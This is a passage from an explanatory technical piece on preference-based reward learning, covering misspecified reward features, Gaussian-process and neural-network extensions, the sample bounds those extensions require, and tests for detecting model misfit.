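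The explanations also add the modelling assumption that people ignore every feature they aren't told to consider, but one participant said they liked balancing the features themselves. Even in simulation, where the assumption held exactly, explanations eventually hindered learning in some settings because the answers no longer showed how to trade the named features against the others. The reward is still linear in a given list of features, so a better prior can't fix the clearance example.

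### What richer models cost

Some of the theory still holds when the reward is modelled as a Gaussian process. Park and Collins approximate the process by w·z, where z is a long list of random wave-shaped functions of the outcomes. The reward is then linear again, with the differences in z as ψ, so the belief stays log-concave if the noise level is known. However, the variance bound for D-optimal designs weakens as the number of dimensions grows. With eight features, it was proportional to 8/n. With 500 random functions it would be proportional to 500/n, so the same guarantee would require over 60 times as many answers. In practice, a prior that favours smooth functions makes learning much faster than this, but only if the person's reward is smooth.

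The conditions are harder to meet for neural networks. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, prove that the error in a non-linear reward's parameters can shrink like 1/√n, where an earlier bound left an error that more data didn't remove. They still assume that the true parameters lie within the learner's class and that the comparisons are informative about every parameter. Each comparison covers only one direction in parameter space, so a network with 4,096 weights needs at least 4,096 comparisons before the theorem can apply. The theorem also assumes independently drawn comparisons, which active selection doesn't provide.

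Zhu also extends active learning to neural networks, with nearly optimal bounds on the number of labels needed, and exponentially fewer labels if the network may abstain. Limiting the complexity of a model class makes such bounds easier to prove, but Chen and colleagues point out that it can also exclude the true reward from the class.

### Detecting a misfit

A learner can also keep a simple model and check whether it fits. Merker and colleagues describe earlier methods in which a robot works out how well its candidate rewards explain a person's input and flags input that none of them explains.

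Such a check works only if it includes questions whose answers the model predicts wrongly. In the clearance example, a learner that asks only about three-unit steps predicts 80% and observes 80%, so it sees no misfit. A direct comparison between one unit of speed and one unit of clearance would reveal the error, because the learner predicts that the owner will choose speed 63% of the time and the true figure is 40%. About 50 answers to this question are enough for a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the misfit.

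But the learner doesn't know in advance which question to test. To test 100 questions with at most a 5% chance of any false alarm, it needs about 112 answers to each, or 11,200 in total. Pooling answers to many random questions takes fewer answers, but can easily miss a misfit that affects only a few of them. Choosing questions by information gain won't by itself find the ones the model gets wrong, because information gain is calculated on the assumption that the model is correct.

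A failed check doesn't identify the cause either. Persistent errors can produce the same mismatch as a missing feature, and a learner that also estimates the noise level may treat a misfit as indecision. If the designers respond by adding a feature, they have used the answers to choose the model, so confidence bounds that assume a model fixed in advance no longer apply to those answers. Collecting new answers for the new model can restore the bounds, but they will still assume that the model contains the true reward.
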